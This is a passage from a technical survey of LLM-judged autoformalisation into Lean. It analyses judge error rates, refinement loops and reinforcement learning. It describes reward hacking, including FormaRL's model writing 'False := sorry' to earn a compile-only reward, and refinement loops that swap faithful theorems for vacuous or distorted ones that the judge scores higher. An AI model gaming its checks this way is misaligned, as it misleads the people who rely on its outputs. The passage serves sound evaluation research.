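Take N outputs that compile, and let e be the share that are unfaithful. Let m be the judge's false acceptance rate, the fraction of unfaithful outputs that it accepts, and let f be its false rejection rate, the fraction of faithful outputs that it rejects. There are eN unfaithful outputs, and the judge rejects e(1 − m)N of them. There are (1 − e)N faithful outputs, and the judge rejects (1 − e)fN of those. N cancels, and the share of rejections that are real errors is

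$$\frac{e(1-m)}{e(1-m)+(1-e)f}$$

Suppose the judge grades 1,000 outputs and is wrong 10% of the time in each direction, which is about what the audits of the Riverside agent imply.

- If the translator is wrong 30% of the time, there are 300 bad outputs and the judge rejects 270. It also rejects 70 of the 700 good ones. Real errors make up 270 of 340 rejections, or 79%.
- If the translator is wrong 1% of the time, there are 10 bad outputs and the judge rejects 9. It also rejects 99 of the 990 good ones. Real errors make up 9 of 108 rejections, or 8%.

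The first case is close to the Riverside agent, where an estimated 30% of compiling outputs were unfaithful and humans confirmed 81% of the rejections. The second is close to the newer models, where only 4 of 54 rejections (7%) caught real errors. A rejection is more likely to be wrong than right when e falls below f/(1 − m + f), the point where the formula equals one half. For this judge, that point is exactly 10%. As a rule of thumb, a rejection is worth believing as long as the translator makes more errors than the judge makes false rejections.

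The measured rates mostly fit this account. GPT-5.2's false rejection rate was about 8% for the Riverside agent. For the newer models it was at least 11% or 12%, or 8% for each if the defective statements and mixed cases are excluded. So the judge may have been slightly worse, but the main change was that the translators had improved.

However, nobody reviewed the outputs that GPT-5.2 *accepted* from the newer models, so their true error rates could be higher than the known 0.5% and 1.4% of compiling outputs. If better translators make subtler mistakes, the judge may also miss a larger fraction of them, and reviewing only the rejected outputs would not reveal this.

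The judge can still rank translators. If m and f are the same for every system and a share s of a system's compiling outputs is faithful, the judge accepts a fraction m + (1 − f − m)s of them. This fraction rises with s whenever m + f < 1, so even a mediocre judge can put two systems in the right order. But its rejection of a single output from a very good system is weak evidence of an error, and an agent that rewrote every rejected output would mostly be rewriting correct translations.

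### Showing the judge the definitions

An obvious fix for the zero-matrix error is to show the judge Mathlib's definitions. The judge may read `A⁻¹` as a mathematician would, but Mathlib defines it slightly differently.

Zhang and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.2. For each output, a program collected up to 30 of the Mathlib terms it used and added their types, descriptions and (if short) definitions to the judge's prompt. They tested it on 74 compiling outputs that the judges had rejected and humans had labelled, grading each three times with the definitions and three times without. Adding the definitions made essentially no difference. Of the 16 outputs that humans considered faithful, GPT-5.2 accepted the same 8 by majority with and without the definitions. Of the 58 unfaithful ones, it accepted 1 without them and none with them. On the 32 outputs from newer models whose rejection the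 review had blamed on the judge, acceptances rose from 10 to 11 with the definitions.

Wang and colleagues got a much more encouraging result with AriaScorer, the judge they built for Aria. AriaScorer first has a model split the source statement into separate assumptions and conclusions. A program then extracts every Mathlib term from the Lean code and looks up its type and a plain-language description. The model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, gets all this in its prompt, compares the source with the code piece by piece, and labels each piece as a perfect match, a minor inconsistency or a major inconsistency. The score is 0 if any piece has a major inconsistency, 1 if every piece is a perfect match, and in between otherwise. A threshold turns the score into a verdict.

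Two of the paper's examples resemble the zero matrix. In one, the source describes a number system with the rules i² = A and j² = B. Aria wrote `QuaternionAlgebra ℝ A B 1`, which looks right, but in Mathlib those arguments mean i² = A + Bi and j² = 1. In the other, the source mentions the quaternion group, which has 8 elements. Aria wrote `QuaternionGroup 1`, which is a cyclic group with 4 elements, instead of `QuaternionGroup 2`. The judge caught both errors when it was given the definitions, but without them it took the names at face value and passed both translations.

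The test set consisted of Aria's 69 compiling outputs on FATE-X. A PhD candidate in algebra who had contributed to Mathlib labelled them, and a second expert checked the labels. There were 52 correct outputs and 17 wrong ones.

| Judge (all use Gemini-2.5-Pro) | Accuracy | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 76.8% | 9 of 17 | 7 of 52 |
| Piece by piece, no definitions | 71.0% | 14 of 17 | 6 of 52 |
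| AriaScorer, lenient threshold | 89.9% | 5 of 17 | 2 of 52 |
| AriaScorer, strict threshold | 82.6% | 2 of 17 | 10 of 52 |

The second row is the team's reimplementation of an earlier method, LeanScorer, which differs from AriaScorer only in lacking the definitions. Adding them cut false acceptances from 14 to 5 and false rejections from 6 to 2. The headline comparison, 89.9% against 71.0%, slightly overstates the benefit, because asking Gemini directly for a verdict did better than LeanScorer. The sample of 17 wrong outputs is also small, but AriaScorer's improvement over asking directly is still substantial.

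Differences between the tests may explain why definitions helped AriaScorer but not the judge in the Riverside experiment. Most of AriaScorer's gain came from fewer false acceptances, which the Riverside experiment could hardly show because it used only outputs that the judges had already rejected. GPT-5.2 may well also know what Mathlib's terms mean in undergraduate topology, whereas research-level algebra has more names that a model can only guess at. I conclude only that definitions probably help a judge that doesn't know them, and that they don't stop a judge from rejecting correct translations for being unusual.

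The strict threshold accepts only 2 wrong outputs but rejects 10 correct ones, which is the usual tradeoff. Wang and colleagues still chose it for their main results, which makes sense for a judge used only for the final score.

They also considered using AriaScorer to guide Aria's revisions, but decided against it for three reasons. In preliminary experiments, fixing errors in meaning often broke the code, and fixing the code brought back errors in meaning, so the agent went back and forth between the two. Running the scorer at every step also took a lot of compute. Finally, an agent revising against AriaScorer might learn what the scorer rates highly instead of learning to translate.

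## Revising a formalisation until the judges' score stops rising

The Aria team decided against letting its judge guide revisions, partly because fixing the meaning kept breaking the code and vice versa. Zhang, Valentino and Freitas (2026) do let judges guide revisions in *Monotonic Reference-Free Refinement for Autoformalization*. Their loop handles this problem by discarding every revision that fails to raise an overall score.

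The task is also bigger than the Riverside agent's. The system receives a theorem and its proof in ordinary language and has to write both in Lean, with a complete proof where the Riverside agent wrote `sorry`. The test problems are 244 olympiad-style theorems from the miniF2F benchmark and 186 undergraduate theorems from ProofNet, a harder benchmark.

### One score for a whole theorem

Lean gives each candidate x a verdict V(x), which is 1 if Lean accepts both the statement and the proof and 0 otherwise. Judges then give three scores between 0 and 1:

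- L, logical preservation: does the code keep the logical structure of the source?
- M, mathematical consistency: does it represent the right objects and operations?
- Q, formal quality: is the code concise and coherent?

The overall score is

$$J(x) = V(x)\cdot\frac{L(x)+M(x)+Q(x)}{3}$$

Multiplying by V gives code that fails in Lean a score of 0, however well it reads. If the system averaged all four numbers instead, a failing draft with perfect marks from the judges would score (0 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75, more than the 0.625 for a draft that passes Lean and gets 0.5 on everything else. With multiplication, the failing draft scores 0 and the passing one scores 0.5.

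Averaging the scores instead of multiplying them changes which model ranks first on miniF2F. GPT-4.1 got judge scores of 90%, 98% and 59% for its first attempts, but only 9% of those attempts passed Lean. Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, a small model trained to write Lean proofs, got 47%, 74% and 50%, and 59% passed. A plain average of the four numbers puts GPT-4.1 ahead, 64% to 57%, while the multiplied score puts Goedel-Prover ahead, 36% to 8%.

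(In the running system, failing code gets a factor of 0.001 instead of 0, so that the loop can still rank failing drafts against each other. A draft that passes Lean and earns even one "yes" from the judges scores at least 0.083, so it always wins.)

GPT-4.1-mini determines L, M and Q by answering nine yes-or-no questions, one at a time. Four are about logical preservation (L), such as whether the code has all the quantifiers right, three are about mathematical consistency (M), and two are about formal quality (Q). Each score is the share of its questions answered "yes", so each quality question is worth 1/6 of the total, compared with 1/12 for each logic question.

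This weighting can favour a wrong translation even if the judges answer all nine questions correctly. For example, the current version might be a faithful translation of the theorem that for every number N there is a prime greater than N, but with a long, repetitive proof. It fails the conciseness question and scores (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.83. A revision changes "every" to "some", which allows a one-line proof. If the revision fails only the question on quantifiers, it scores (0.75 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.92, and the loop replaces the right theorem with a trivial one. If it also fails the question about logical relationships, the scores tie and the loop keeps the faithful version. The Riverside rubric avoids this problem because a material difference in meaning caps the grade at 6 out of 10.

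### One iteration

At the start of each round, Goedel-Prover and a similar model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, each write a new version from scratch. If Lean rejects a version, both models try to repair it using the error messages, and the two repairs replace it in the pool of candidates.

From the second round on, the system also revises the best version so far, using as feedback the explanation the judge writes with each yes or no. In one example, the feedback is that a proof about logarithms states several intermediate steps separately when it could combine them. Two general-purpose models, Seed-Coder-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, revise in response to comments on meaning, and DeepSeek-Prover does so for comments on formal quality. Revisions that fail in Lean go through the same repair step.

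The judges then score the candidates. The highest-scoring candidate replaces the current version only if its score is strictly higher. The loop ends after six rounds, or earlier if a version gets a perfect score.

The acceptance step has to discard many revisions. When Qwen2.5-7B revised DeepSeek-Prover's first miniF2F drafts using comments on logical preservation, the score for logical preservation rose from 55% to 56%, but the share that passed Lean fell from 50% to 4%. With the same comments, Seed-Coder gained 10 points on logical preservation but still broke more than half of the working code. Aria describes this problem.

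The process takes an average of 53 calls to the models that write Lean and 192 calls to the judge per theorem. The judge answers nine questions about each candidate, one per call, so it scores about 21 candidates.

### What "monotonic" means here

The judges' score is monotonic, meaning it can't go down, because the loop keeps only versions that raise it. Lan Zhang and colleagues also want to make a claim about true quality, which is the value J would have if L, M and Q were the correct scores instead of a judge's estimates. This requires assumptions about how wrong the judges can be.

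They assume first that a judge's score for a given candidate is stable, so that asking again gives the same number. The second assumption is that each score has an error margin. For logical preservation, with $\hat L$ as the judge's estimate and $m_L$ as the margin, it says

$$\Pr\left(\hat L(x) - m_L \le L(x)\right) \ge 1 - \delta_L$$

In words, the judge overrates a candidate by more than the margin with probability at most $\delta_L$. The other two scores have margins of their own. Subtracting the margins from the estimates gives a lower confidence bound for J, a value that true quality probably exceeds:

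$$B(x) = V(x)\cdot\frac{(\hat L - m_L)+(\hat M - m_M)+(\hat Q - m_Q)}{3}$$

If each margin fails 10% of the time and the three errors are independent, the bound holds with probability at least 0.9³, or about 73%. Independence is doubtful when one model answers all nine questions, but without it the probability is still at least 70%.

The main theorem says that in every round, either true quality does not fall or the lower bound rises. The "or" is important. Suppose that the average margin is 0.20, and consider this replacement:

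| | Judges' score | Lower bound | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| New version | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

The loop accepts the new version because its lower bound is higher, even though the translation has become worse. The theorem still holds, since each version's true quality exceeds its bound.

When both versions pass Lean, the same margins appear in both bounds and cancel, so B rises by exactly as much as the judges' score. Saying that the lower bound rises is therefore the same as saying that the judges' score rises, which the acceptance rule already ensured. The margins don't affect which version is kept. The theorem would hold even for a judge that consistently rewarded short variable names, because a margin of 1 satisfies the second assumption for any judge.

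Guaranteeing that each revision improves true quality would require a stricter rule. If the judges can be wrong by 0.20 in either direction, the loop would have to accept only revisions that raise the score by more than 0.40, since the old version might be underrated and the new one overrated. This rule would also need a limit on how much the judges can underrate a version, which Lan Zhang and colleagues leave outside the scope of their work. And it would block every revision of a version that scores 0.60 or more, since no score can exceed 1.

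The second theorem, that the process converges, is also about the score. A score that never falls and can't exceed 1 has to level off, but it can do so while the translation is still bad.

### Does the margin survive selection?

The second assumption is about a single candidate, but the loop scores many and keeps the one with the highest score. As with repeated resubmission, more candidates give the judge more chances to err. If the judge has an independent 5% chance of overrating each candidate by more than the margin, it has about a 66% chance of overrating at least one of 21 by that much. An overrated candidate is also more likely than the others to get the top score. A margin that is safe for a random candidate is therefore too small for the winner, which is a general effect of selecting by a proxy.

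Noise in the judges' scores makes this worse. The assumption that scores are stable is optimistic, since GPT-5.2 gave identical texts a 10 and a 2 in the Riverside experiments. The loop scores each version once and keeps the result, so if a version scores high by chance, later versions have to beat that score.

Lan Zhang and colleagues say that the margin absorbs "distributional drift", which would include the effects of selection, but they only assume that it is large enough to do so. They later estimated margins by comparing the judge with a human expert who graded outputs from the loop. Those outputs had already been through selection, which makes the estimate more credible. But it covers only one judge's errors over six rounds with these particular writers, and a longer search could need larger margins.

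The published averages allow a more direct check of whether one fixed margin is enough. If it is, the judge should overrate the kept versions about as much at the end as at the beginning. The table shows GPT-4.1-mini's average score minus the human expert's, in percentage points, so a negative number means the judge was harsher than the expert.

| | miniF2F, round 1 | miniF2F, round 6 | ProofNet, round 1 | ProofNet, round 6 |
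|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical preservation | −10.7 | +4.8 | −14.1 | −10.5 |
| Mathematical consistency | +12.6 | +15.0 | +14.5 | +9.8 |
| Formal quality | +27.3 | +51.2 | +33.3 | +61.0 |

The judge's overrating of formal quality nearly doubled on both benchmarks. On ProofNet, the loop raised the judge's average score from 58% to 83%, while the expert's average fell from 24% to 22%.

Part of the gap arises because the judge was asked whether the code was concise and free of contradictions, while the expert graded clarity, readability and usefulness on a three-point scale. That could explain a constant gap, but it's less clear why the gap would grow, unless the loop was improving features the expert didn't care about. In that case, the judge's questions were a poor proxy for quality, and more rounds widened the gap.

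The scores for meaning remained much more reliable. On miniF2F, the judge went from underrating logical preservation to slightly overrating it. On ProofNet, neither of the two meaning scores showed much sign of inflation, and the expert's score for mathematical consistency rose more than the judge's.

### Six rounds, three graders

GPT-4.1-mini gave the feedback, chose which versions to keep and supplied the main reported scores of 90.3% on miniF2F and 52.5% on ProofNet. To check that the loop wasn't just raising this one judge's scores, Lan Zhang and colleagues had two graders with no influence on the loop score the kept versions after every round. These were the human expert and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model from a different company, though from the same family as one of the models that revise the drafts.

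All figures are percentages, and the graders' columns give the overall score J.

| Round | miniF2F: passed Lean | GPT | Qwen | Human | ProofNet: passed Lean | GPT | Qwen | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.1 | 57.0 | 26.1 | 49.5 | 36.0 | 18.8 | 7.8 | 15.7 |
| 2 | 95.9 | 75.3 | 34.1 | 59.6 | 54.8 | 34.1 | 11.2 | 28.3 |
| 3 | 99.6 | 82.8 | 38.0 | 63.3 | 62.9 | 41.4 | 12.4 | 33.6 |
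| 4 | 100 | 86.9 | 39.8 | 65.2 | 67.7 | 45.9 | 12.7 | 35.8 |
| 5 | 100 | 89.4 | 40.1 | 66.1 | 73.1 | 49.3 | 13.8 | 38.6 |
| 6 | 100 | 90.3 | 40.8 | 66.6 | 78.0 | 52.5 | 14.5 | 41.0 |

The scores from all three graders rose in every round on both benchmarks, which is good evidence that the loop produces better output than a single round does. But GPT-4.1-mini's scores rose the most. On miniF2F, the gains were 33 points for GPT-4.1-mini, 17 for the expert and 15 for Qwen. On ProofNet, they were 34 for GPT-4.1-mini, 25 for the expert and 7 for Qwen.

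The graders disagree even more about perfect translations. After six rounds, GPT-4.1-mini gave full marks to 120 of the 244 miniF2F theorems and the expert to 22. On ProofNet the counts were 33 and 15 out of 186. The expert's low scores for formal quality probably explain much of the gap, so it doesn't follow that 98 of the miniF2F translations were unfaithful.

The rising curves also share an ingredient. Lean's verdict multiplies every grader's score, so each grader's J tends to rise when more theorems pass Lean, whatever that grader thinks of them. Dividing J by the share that passed gives the average quality of the passing theorems alone. On ProofNet, the expert's figure goes from 44% to 53% over the first three rounds and then stays at about 53%. Qwen's falls slightly over the six rounds, from 22% to 19%. So after round three, the expert's overall score on ProofNet rose because more theorems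 passed Lean, while those that passed were no better on average. (They may have been harder ones, which would hide some improvement.)

A single expert gave these scores, and a second could have given noticeably different ones. In *Beyond Gold Standards* (2025), an earlier paper by the same three authors, two people ranked three translations of each of 100 statements. They produced the same ranking for 38% of the miniF2F statements and 22% of the ProofNet ones, and they agreed on about 70% of pairs of translations. Random rankings without ties would agree 17% of the time on all three and 50% of the time on pairs. The upward trend is more trustworthy than the scores themselves, because one person's changing standards are unlikely to have produced an increase in all six rounds.

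### Provable is not the same as faithful

On ProofNet, all three graders' scores for logical preservation fell slightly in the later rounds. The expert's score rose from 63% to 72% by round three, then fell to 69% by round six. GPT-4.1-mini's score fell from 62% to 58% over the same three rounds, and Qwen's had been falling since round one. Meanwhile, the share of theorems that passed Lean rose from 63% to 78%, and every overall score kept rising.

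The likely cause is the factor V. A perfectly faithful statement with a broken proof scores almost nothing, while a distorted statement with a working proof can score 0.5 or more, so the loop can raise the score by replacing the first with the second. In an experiment on the repair step, Goedel-Prover repaired GPT-4.1's ProofNet drafts. The share that passed Lean rose by 7 points, and the overall score rose by almost 5, even though the average score for logical preservation fell from 92% to 60%.

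Some users, such as those who need working Lean files, may prefer this trade. But a failed proof is obvious to everyone, while a valid proof of a distorted theorem looks like a success, which makes it more dangerous if nobody reads the statement.

A variant of the system makes the choice concrete. Lan Zhang and colleagues also ran the loop with GPT-5.4 as the only writer. Its final score on ProofNet was just 20%, compared with 52% for the group of small models, because only 40 of its 186 theorems passed Lean. But GPT-4.1-mini gave full marks to 29 of those 40. The small models got 145 theorems past Lean, and 33 of them earned full marks. A user who wanted to trust whatever came out might well choose the system with the much lower score. (The judge and GPT-5.4 are both OpenAI models, so the judge may favour it somewhat.)

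In the extreme case, a statement's hypotheses contradict each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the proof is easy and V is 1. Mei and Douglas (2026), in *Beyond LLM Judge*, found an example in their translation of a reference work on special functions: a statement with two hypotheses about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals that could not both be true. A judge had still called the statement faithful after reading a translation of it back into English.

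A program now tests for this by replacing the theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and checking whether the proof still compiles. If it does, the proof never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses are contradictory. Where possible, another program evaluates both sides of a formula at sample points.

Mei and Douglas also measured how many wrong translations a judge accepts when used alone. GPT-5.5, a far stronger model than GPT-4.1-mini, accepted 176 translations from a labelled version of ProofNet, of which 26 (14.8%) were wrong. Combining direct judging with back-translation and the mechanical tests led to 153 being accepted, of which 14 (9.2%) were wrong. However, the combination also flagged 14.7% of the correct translations, compared with 8.0% for the judge alone. Over half of the translations in this test set were wrong, so a better translator would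 have fewer errors among its accepted outputs under either method.

### How much of the gain comes from revising?

In the GPT-5.4 variant, GPT-5.4 wrote fresh drafts and repaired the ones that Lean rejected, but it never saw the judge's comments. Its score still rose in every round, from 37% to 56% on miniF2F and from 10% to 20% on ProofNet. The judge only chose among drafts in this variant, so a steadily rising score is not evidence that the judge's comments help.

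The acceptance rule clearly helps models that revise their own work from Lean's error messages. Without it, Goedel-Prover's score on miniF2F fell from 39% to 31% over six rounds. GPT-5.4's score rose from 27% to 48% without the rule, but less reliably than with it.

The full system also beats best-of-8 sampling from the best single small model, scoring 90% to 69% on miniF2F and 52% to 27% on ProofNet. But best-of-8 used 8 writing calls per theorem, while the full system used about 53, from several different models. A fairer comparison would give both the same number of calls, or remove only the revisions made from judges' comments from the full system. Without one, it's hard to say how much the comments add to repeated sampling, repair and selection.

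### Critique agents without an acceptance rule

*MASA* (Zhang, Valentino and Freitas, 2025) presents an earlier toolkit by the same researchers for building such loops from interchangeable agents. A "hard" critique agent passes on the proof assistant's error messages. A "soft" one uses a language model to judge whether the code has some property, and returns a yes or no with an explanation. Refinement agents rewrite the code in response to either kind of critique.

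In MASA's full loop, code that fails the compile check goes to the agent that repairs errors. Code that passes goes to the judge, and if the judge rates it unfaithful, another agent revises the meaning. The new version replaces the old one even if it's worse.

With GPT-4.1-mini in every role, the share of miniF2F statements that both compiled and satisfied the judge rose steadily to 62%. With Qwen2.5-7B, it stopped rising after the first iteration, at 35%, mainly because the model was bad at fixing errors. So a strong enough writer doesn't need an acceptance rule, at least by this measure. However, GPT-4.1-mini also did the final grading, and no human or outside judge checked the result.

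A single round of revision can raise one kind of quality while lowering another. When DeepSeek-Math-7B revised its drafts after comments on faithfulness, the share that GPT-4.1-mini judged faithful rose from 39% to 48%, but the share it judged well formed fell from 48% to 39%. When GPT-4.1-mini revised the same drafts, both shares rose to at least 80%.

### A list of faults in place of a score

A single number tells the agent that something is wrong but not where. Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026), in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*, replace it with eight separate checks, each of which reports the parts that fail. Four read the proof assistant's output and cover matters such as syntax and types. For the other four, a language model checks these points:

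- every symbol stands for something in the source or the library
- every formal statement matches its source sentence
- every claim in the source appears in the code
- the conclusion follows from the steps

The agent receives the names of the failing parts and repairs them. A new version replaces the old one if it passes all eight checks or gets closer to acceptance by the proof assistant. Otherwise, it has to resolve at least one of the judges' complaints without causing a new one. This last condition would have blocked the swap in the example about primes, where a shorter proof made up for a wrong quantifier. The second condition, progress with the proof assistant, has the same weakness as the factor V because it overrides any new complaint about meaning.

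Xu and colleagues then ask how such a loop can turn a correct translation into a wrong one. The loop stops as soon as a version passes every check, so a correct first draft is only at risk if the checks wrongly reject it:

$$\Pr(\text{first draft correct, final output wrong}) \le \Pr(\text{first draft correct, checks reject it})$$

If 70% of first drafts are correct and the checks reject 10% of those, the loop can make a correct draft wrong on at most 7% of all problems. It does so only if the acceptance rule lets a harmful revision through. This could happen if the revision changes something that no check covers, the relevant judge misses the error, or progress with the proof assistant overrides the judges.

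The monotonic system carries a similar risk because it stops early only at a perfect score. A faithful translation with a long-winded proof stays in the loop, and each later round could replace it with a worse version that the judge scores higher. According to GPT-4.1-mini's scores, half of the miniF2F theorems and 82% of the ProofNet ones never reached a perfect score.

Adding a check can increase the number of wrong outputs that pass if it rejects a correct version and the loop then accepts a wrong one. Xu and colleagues show that, for a fixed sequence of candidates, this increase is at most the share of problems where the loop would have returned a correct answer without the new check, multiplied by the check's false rejection rate. If those are 60% and 5%, the new check can add at most 3 percentage points of wrong outputs, and it may remove many more.

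In the experiments, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the translations and GPT-5.4-mini ran the judges' checks. The loop had the highest rates of proof-assistant acceptance and faithfulness on both miniF2F and ProofNet, ahead of single drafts, ten drafts with reranking, Self-Refine and the similar method Reflexion. A judge outside the loop scored faithfulness, which is an improvement on MASA's design, but that judge was also DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the model was grading its own translations.

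An earlier version of the paper compared a list of faults with a single score plus a written explanation, keeping the rest of the loop the same. With the list, about 67% of ProofNet translations passed Lean, compared with 58% or 59% with the single score. On miniF2F the difference was under 2 points. These pass rates don't measure whether the extra translations were faithful.

In the earlier version's results on ProntoQA, a set of simple logic puzzles, the average score on the checks rose by 1.4 points between two rounds, while the share of translations from which an automatic prover derived the right answer fell by 2.4. This happened in all three runs. Xu and colleagues think the first drafts assumed too much, which let the prover reach some right answers by accident, and that the revisions removed those assumptions. If so, the translations may have improved even though the prover derived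 fewer right answers from them.

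## Training a translator to consult a judge: ATF and ReForm

The loop by Lan Zhang and colleagues passes drafts between models whose weights stay fixed. A developer can instead train one model to check and revise its own drafts. The judge then comments on drafts and also determines which of the model's behaviors training strengthens.

### Rewarding code that compiles

In reinforcement learning for autoformalisation, the model writes several translations of each problem, a program scores them, and training makes the above-average ones more likely. The compile check is a tempting score because it is cheap and always gives the same answer. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *FormaRL*, tried rewarding nothing else, and their model soon stopped translating. For an exercise about complex functions whose imaginary part is constant, it wrote this:

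```
theorem realPartConstantImpliesConstant : False := sorry
```

Nobody can prove `False`, but it is a well-formed claim, so the line compiles in Lean. The name is also wrong, because the exercise is about the imaginary part. On ProofNet, 100% of this model's outputs compiled, but a judge accepted none of them.

Rewarding only the judge's verdict failed in the opposite way. The model copied the English problem into its answer. The judge accepted 75% of these outputs, but almost none compiled.

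FormaRL therefore gives a reward of 1 if an output passes both checks and 0 otherwise. After training on 859 problems without reference translations, a small model got 26% of ProofNet problems past both checks on its first attempt, up from 4%.

Sorg (2025), in *Online Reinforcement Learning for Autoformalization*, also finds that a compile-only reward produces valid but vacuous statements, and adds a measure of meaning to the reward. This measure is an equivalence test such as BEq+ when a reference translation exists, and otherwise the similarity between embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's content). *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization*, by Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, found that BEq+ correlates strongly with human judgment. Sorg also penalises the model for drifting too far from its starting behaviour. Rewarding meaning kept the model on task, but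 in the best run equivalence with the references improved only modestly, while the share of first attempts that compiled rose from 17% to 26%.

How the two rewards combine also matters. *MathForm* (2026) uses the same all-or-nothing rule as FormaRL, whereas *Mathesis* (2025) gives one point for compiling and adds another for correct meaning. Adding the rewards lets a weak model learn before it can pass both checks, but it also gives `False := sorry` half the maximum reward because it compiles.

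Even the combined reward can miss a vacuous theorem. Huang and colleagues show a typical output from the model they trained on both checks. Its hypothesis should say "for every set U, *if* U is open, then...", but it says "for every set U, U is open *and*...". Not every set is open, so the hypothesis is false and any conclusion follows from it.

To look for reward hacking, Huang and colleagues had people review 100 samples from their trained model and 100 from an older translator without this training. Among outputs that compiled, a judge accepted 50% of the trained model's and the reviewers accepted 39%. For the older translator, the figures were 37% and 25%. The judge's acceptance rate was about 12 points higher than the reviewers' for both models, so the trained model had apparently not learned to exploit the judge's errors. However, this judge was Qwen2.5-7B, and the training had used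 DeepSeek-V3, so the comparison could miss exploits that work only on DeepSeek-V3.

### ATF: a compiler and two judges on call

*Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes ATF, a model that can call two tools while it translates. One compiles the code and returns any error messages. The other sends the problem and the code to two judges, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, and passes the code only if both accept it. If either rejects it, ATF receives an explanation of the fault. ATF can consult the judges only after a draft compiles, and it must start with the compiler again after every revision. It stops when a draft passes both checks or it runs out of attempts.

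ATF itself started as Qwen3-32B, so one of its judges is the model it was built from. Training had three stages:

- Claude 4 Sonnet translated problems with the two tools, and the model learned to imitate about 24,000 of these runs. The training skipped the tools' replies, so that the model would learn to call the tools instead of inventing their answers.
- The model then attempted the rest of a set of 178,000 competition problems. Guo and colleagues kept the runs that passed both checks after fewer than eight revisions, retrained the model on them, and repeated the process with the problems that had failed.
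- The model sometimes made the same mistake several times in a row. Guo and colleagues therefore collected 10,000 pairs of runs on the same problem, where one run needed at least three more revisions than the other, and trained the model to prefer the shorter run.

In the second and third stages, the judges' verdicts determine what the model learns from. A run can be short because the first draft was good or because it contained the kind of mistake that the judges miss, and the training has no way to distinguish the two cases.

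### How good are the two judges?

Guo and colleagues tested the judges on slightly wrong translations. They took 800 problems with existing Lean translations and had Gemini-2.5-Pro make small changes to each translation, such as replacing "and" with "or" or < with ≤. The altered versions still compiled and had more than 95% character-level similarity to the originals, but people had confirmed that their meaning was different.

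| Judge | Wrong statements accepted | Right statements rejected |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 9.5% | 26.3% |
| Both must accept | 5.8% | 40.3% |

If the two judges made their mistakes independently, both would accept only 0.8% of the wrong statements (8.3% of 9.5%). The actual figure is seven times higher, so the judges mostly accept the same wrong statements. Adding the second judge removes about a third of the false acceptances, but the pair rejects two in five correct statements.

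### What each tool adds

Guo and colleagues measured the benefit of each tool by comparing ATF with versions that lacked one or both. The table shows the percentage of first attempts that compiled, followed by the percentage that the judges also accepted. One attempt can include several revisions.

| Tools | FormalMath-Lite | ProverBench | CombiBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8 / 72.9 | 73.9 / 60.9 | 50.8 / 23.7 |
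| Compiler | 97.9 / 81.1 | 94.3 / 75.7 | 86.7 / 41.7 |
| Compiler and judges | 97.9 / 94.5 | 94.3 / 89.8 | 86.7 / 65.4 |

As with the Riverside agent, compiler feedback increases the number of accepted translations but widens the compile–faithfulness gap. On CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems unlike those in the training data, the gap grows from 27 to 45 points. Adding the judges shrinks it to 21.

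But the judges that ATF consults also grade it here, so its scores are high partly because it revises its outputs to satisfy them. Guo and colleagues therefore had three experts grade 100 outputs per benchmark from ATF and from some of its rivals. The strongest rival was Goedel-V2-Formalizer-32B, a translator of the same size that never consults the judges.

| Percentage accepted | Goedel: judges | Goedel: experts | ATF: judges | ATF: experts |
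|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath-Lite | 85.4 | 92 | 94.5 | 95 |
| ProverBench | 79.7 | 81 | 89.8 | 85 |
| CombiBench | 36.3 | 22 | 65.4 | 49 |

On the first two benchmarks, ATF leads by 9 and 10 points according to the judges but by only 3 and 4 according to the experts. With 100 outputs per benchmark, leads of 3 or 4 points could be chance. On CombiBench, ATF leads by 29 points with the judges and 27 with the experts, so the improvement there is real. The judges overrated both systems on CombiBench by around 15 points, which suggests that the problem is more that they judge combinatorics badly than that ATF has learned to exploit their errors.

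This evidence has two weaknesses. The experts could see the judges' verdicts and explanations, which probably pulled their grades towards the judges'. They also graded only the finished system, not the version without the consistency check, so nobody has measured by hand how much the judges' feedback contributes.

### A tea party that cannot happen

Guo and colleagues illustrate ATF with a problem about a club of 100 women. Each has had tea with exactly 56 of the others, and the 50 on the board have all had tea with one another. The task is to prove that the club splits into two groups in which everyone has had tea with everyone else. ATF's first draft failed to compile. Its second passed both checks, and it expresses the condition about the board like this:

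```
∃ (S : Finset (Fin 100)), S.card = 50 ∧
  ∀ u ∈ S, ∀ v ∈ S, G.Adj u v
```

In words, there is a set S of 50 women such that any u and v in S have had tea together. The code doesn't require u and v to be different people, so each woman in S must have had tea with herself. ATF represents the club as a `SimpleGraph`, and in Mathlib no point of a simple graph is connected to itself. The hypothesis can therefore never hold, so the theorem is trivially true. In their explanation, the judges call the translation "exact".

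Goedel's translation of the same problem does include the condition that the two women are different. (It fails for another reason, because it misplaces the assumption about the board.)

Mistakes like this matter more as the number of attempts grows. The consistency check passes 69.5% of drafts on the first try and 8.8% on the eighth. If every eighth draft were wrong and the judges erred as often as they do on near misses, the check would still pass 5.8% of those drafts. A pass after seven rejections is therefore much weaker evidence that a draft is correct than a pass on the first try.

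The same flaw affects scores that count a problem as solved if any of several attempts passes. ATF solves 100% of CombiBench by that measure with 32 attempts, but if the judges' errors were independent, there would be about an 85% chance that at least one of 32 wrong translations passed. Huang and colleagues avoid this in FormaRL by sending the judge only the first candidate that compiles.

### ReForm: drafts and critiques in one sequence

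ATF relies on other models' judgments, while *ReForm* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to judge its own translations. Given a problem, the model writes a translation, then a critique that ends in "correct" or "incorrect". If the verdict is "incorrect", it writes a new translation and critique, and it repeats this until the verdict is "correct". The model generates all of this as one continuous text, without calling a compiler or an outside judge.

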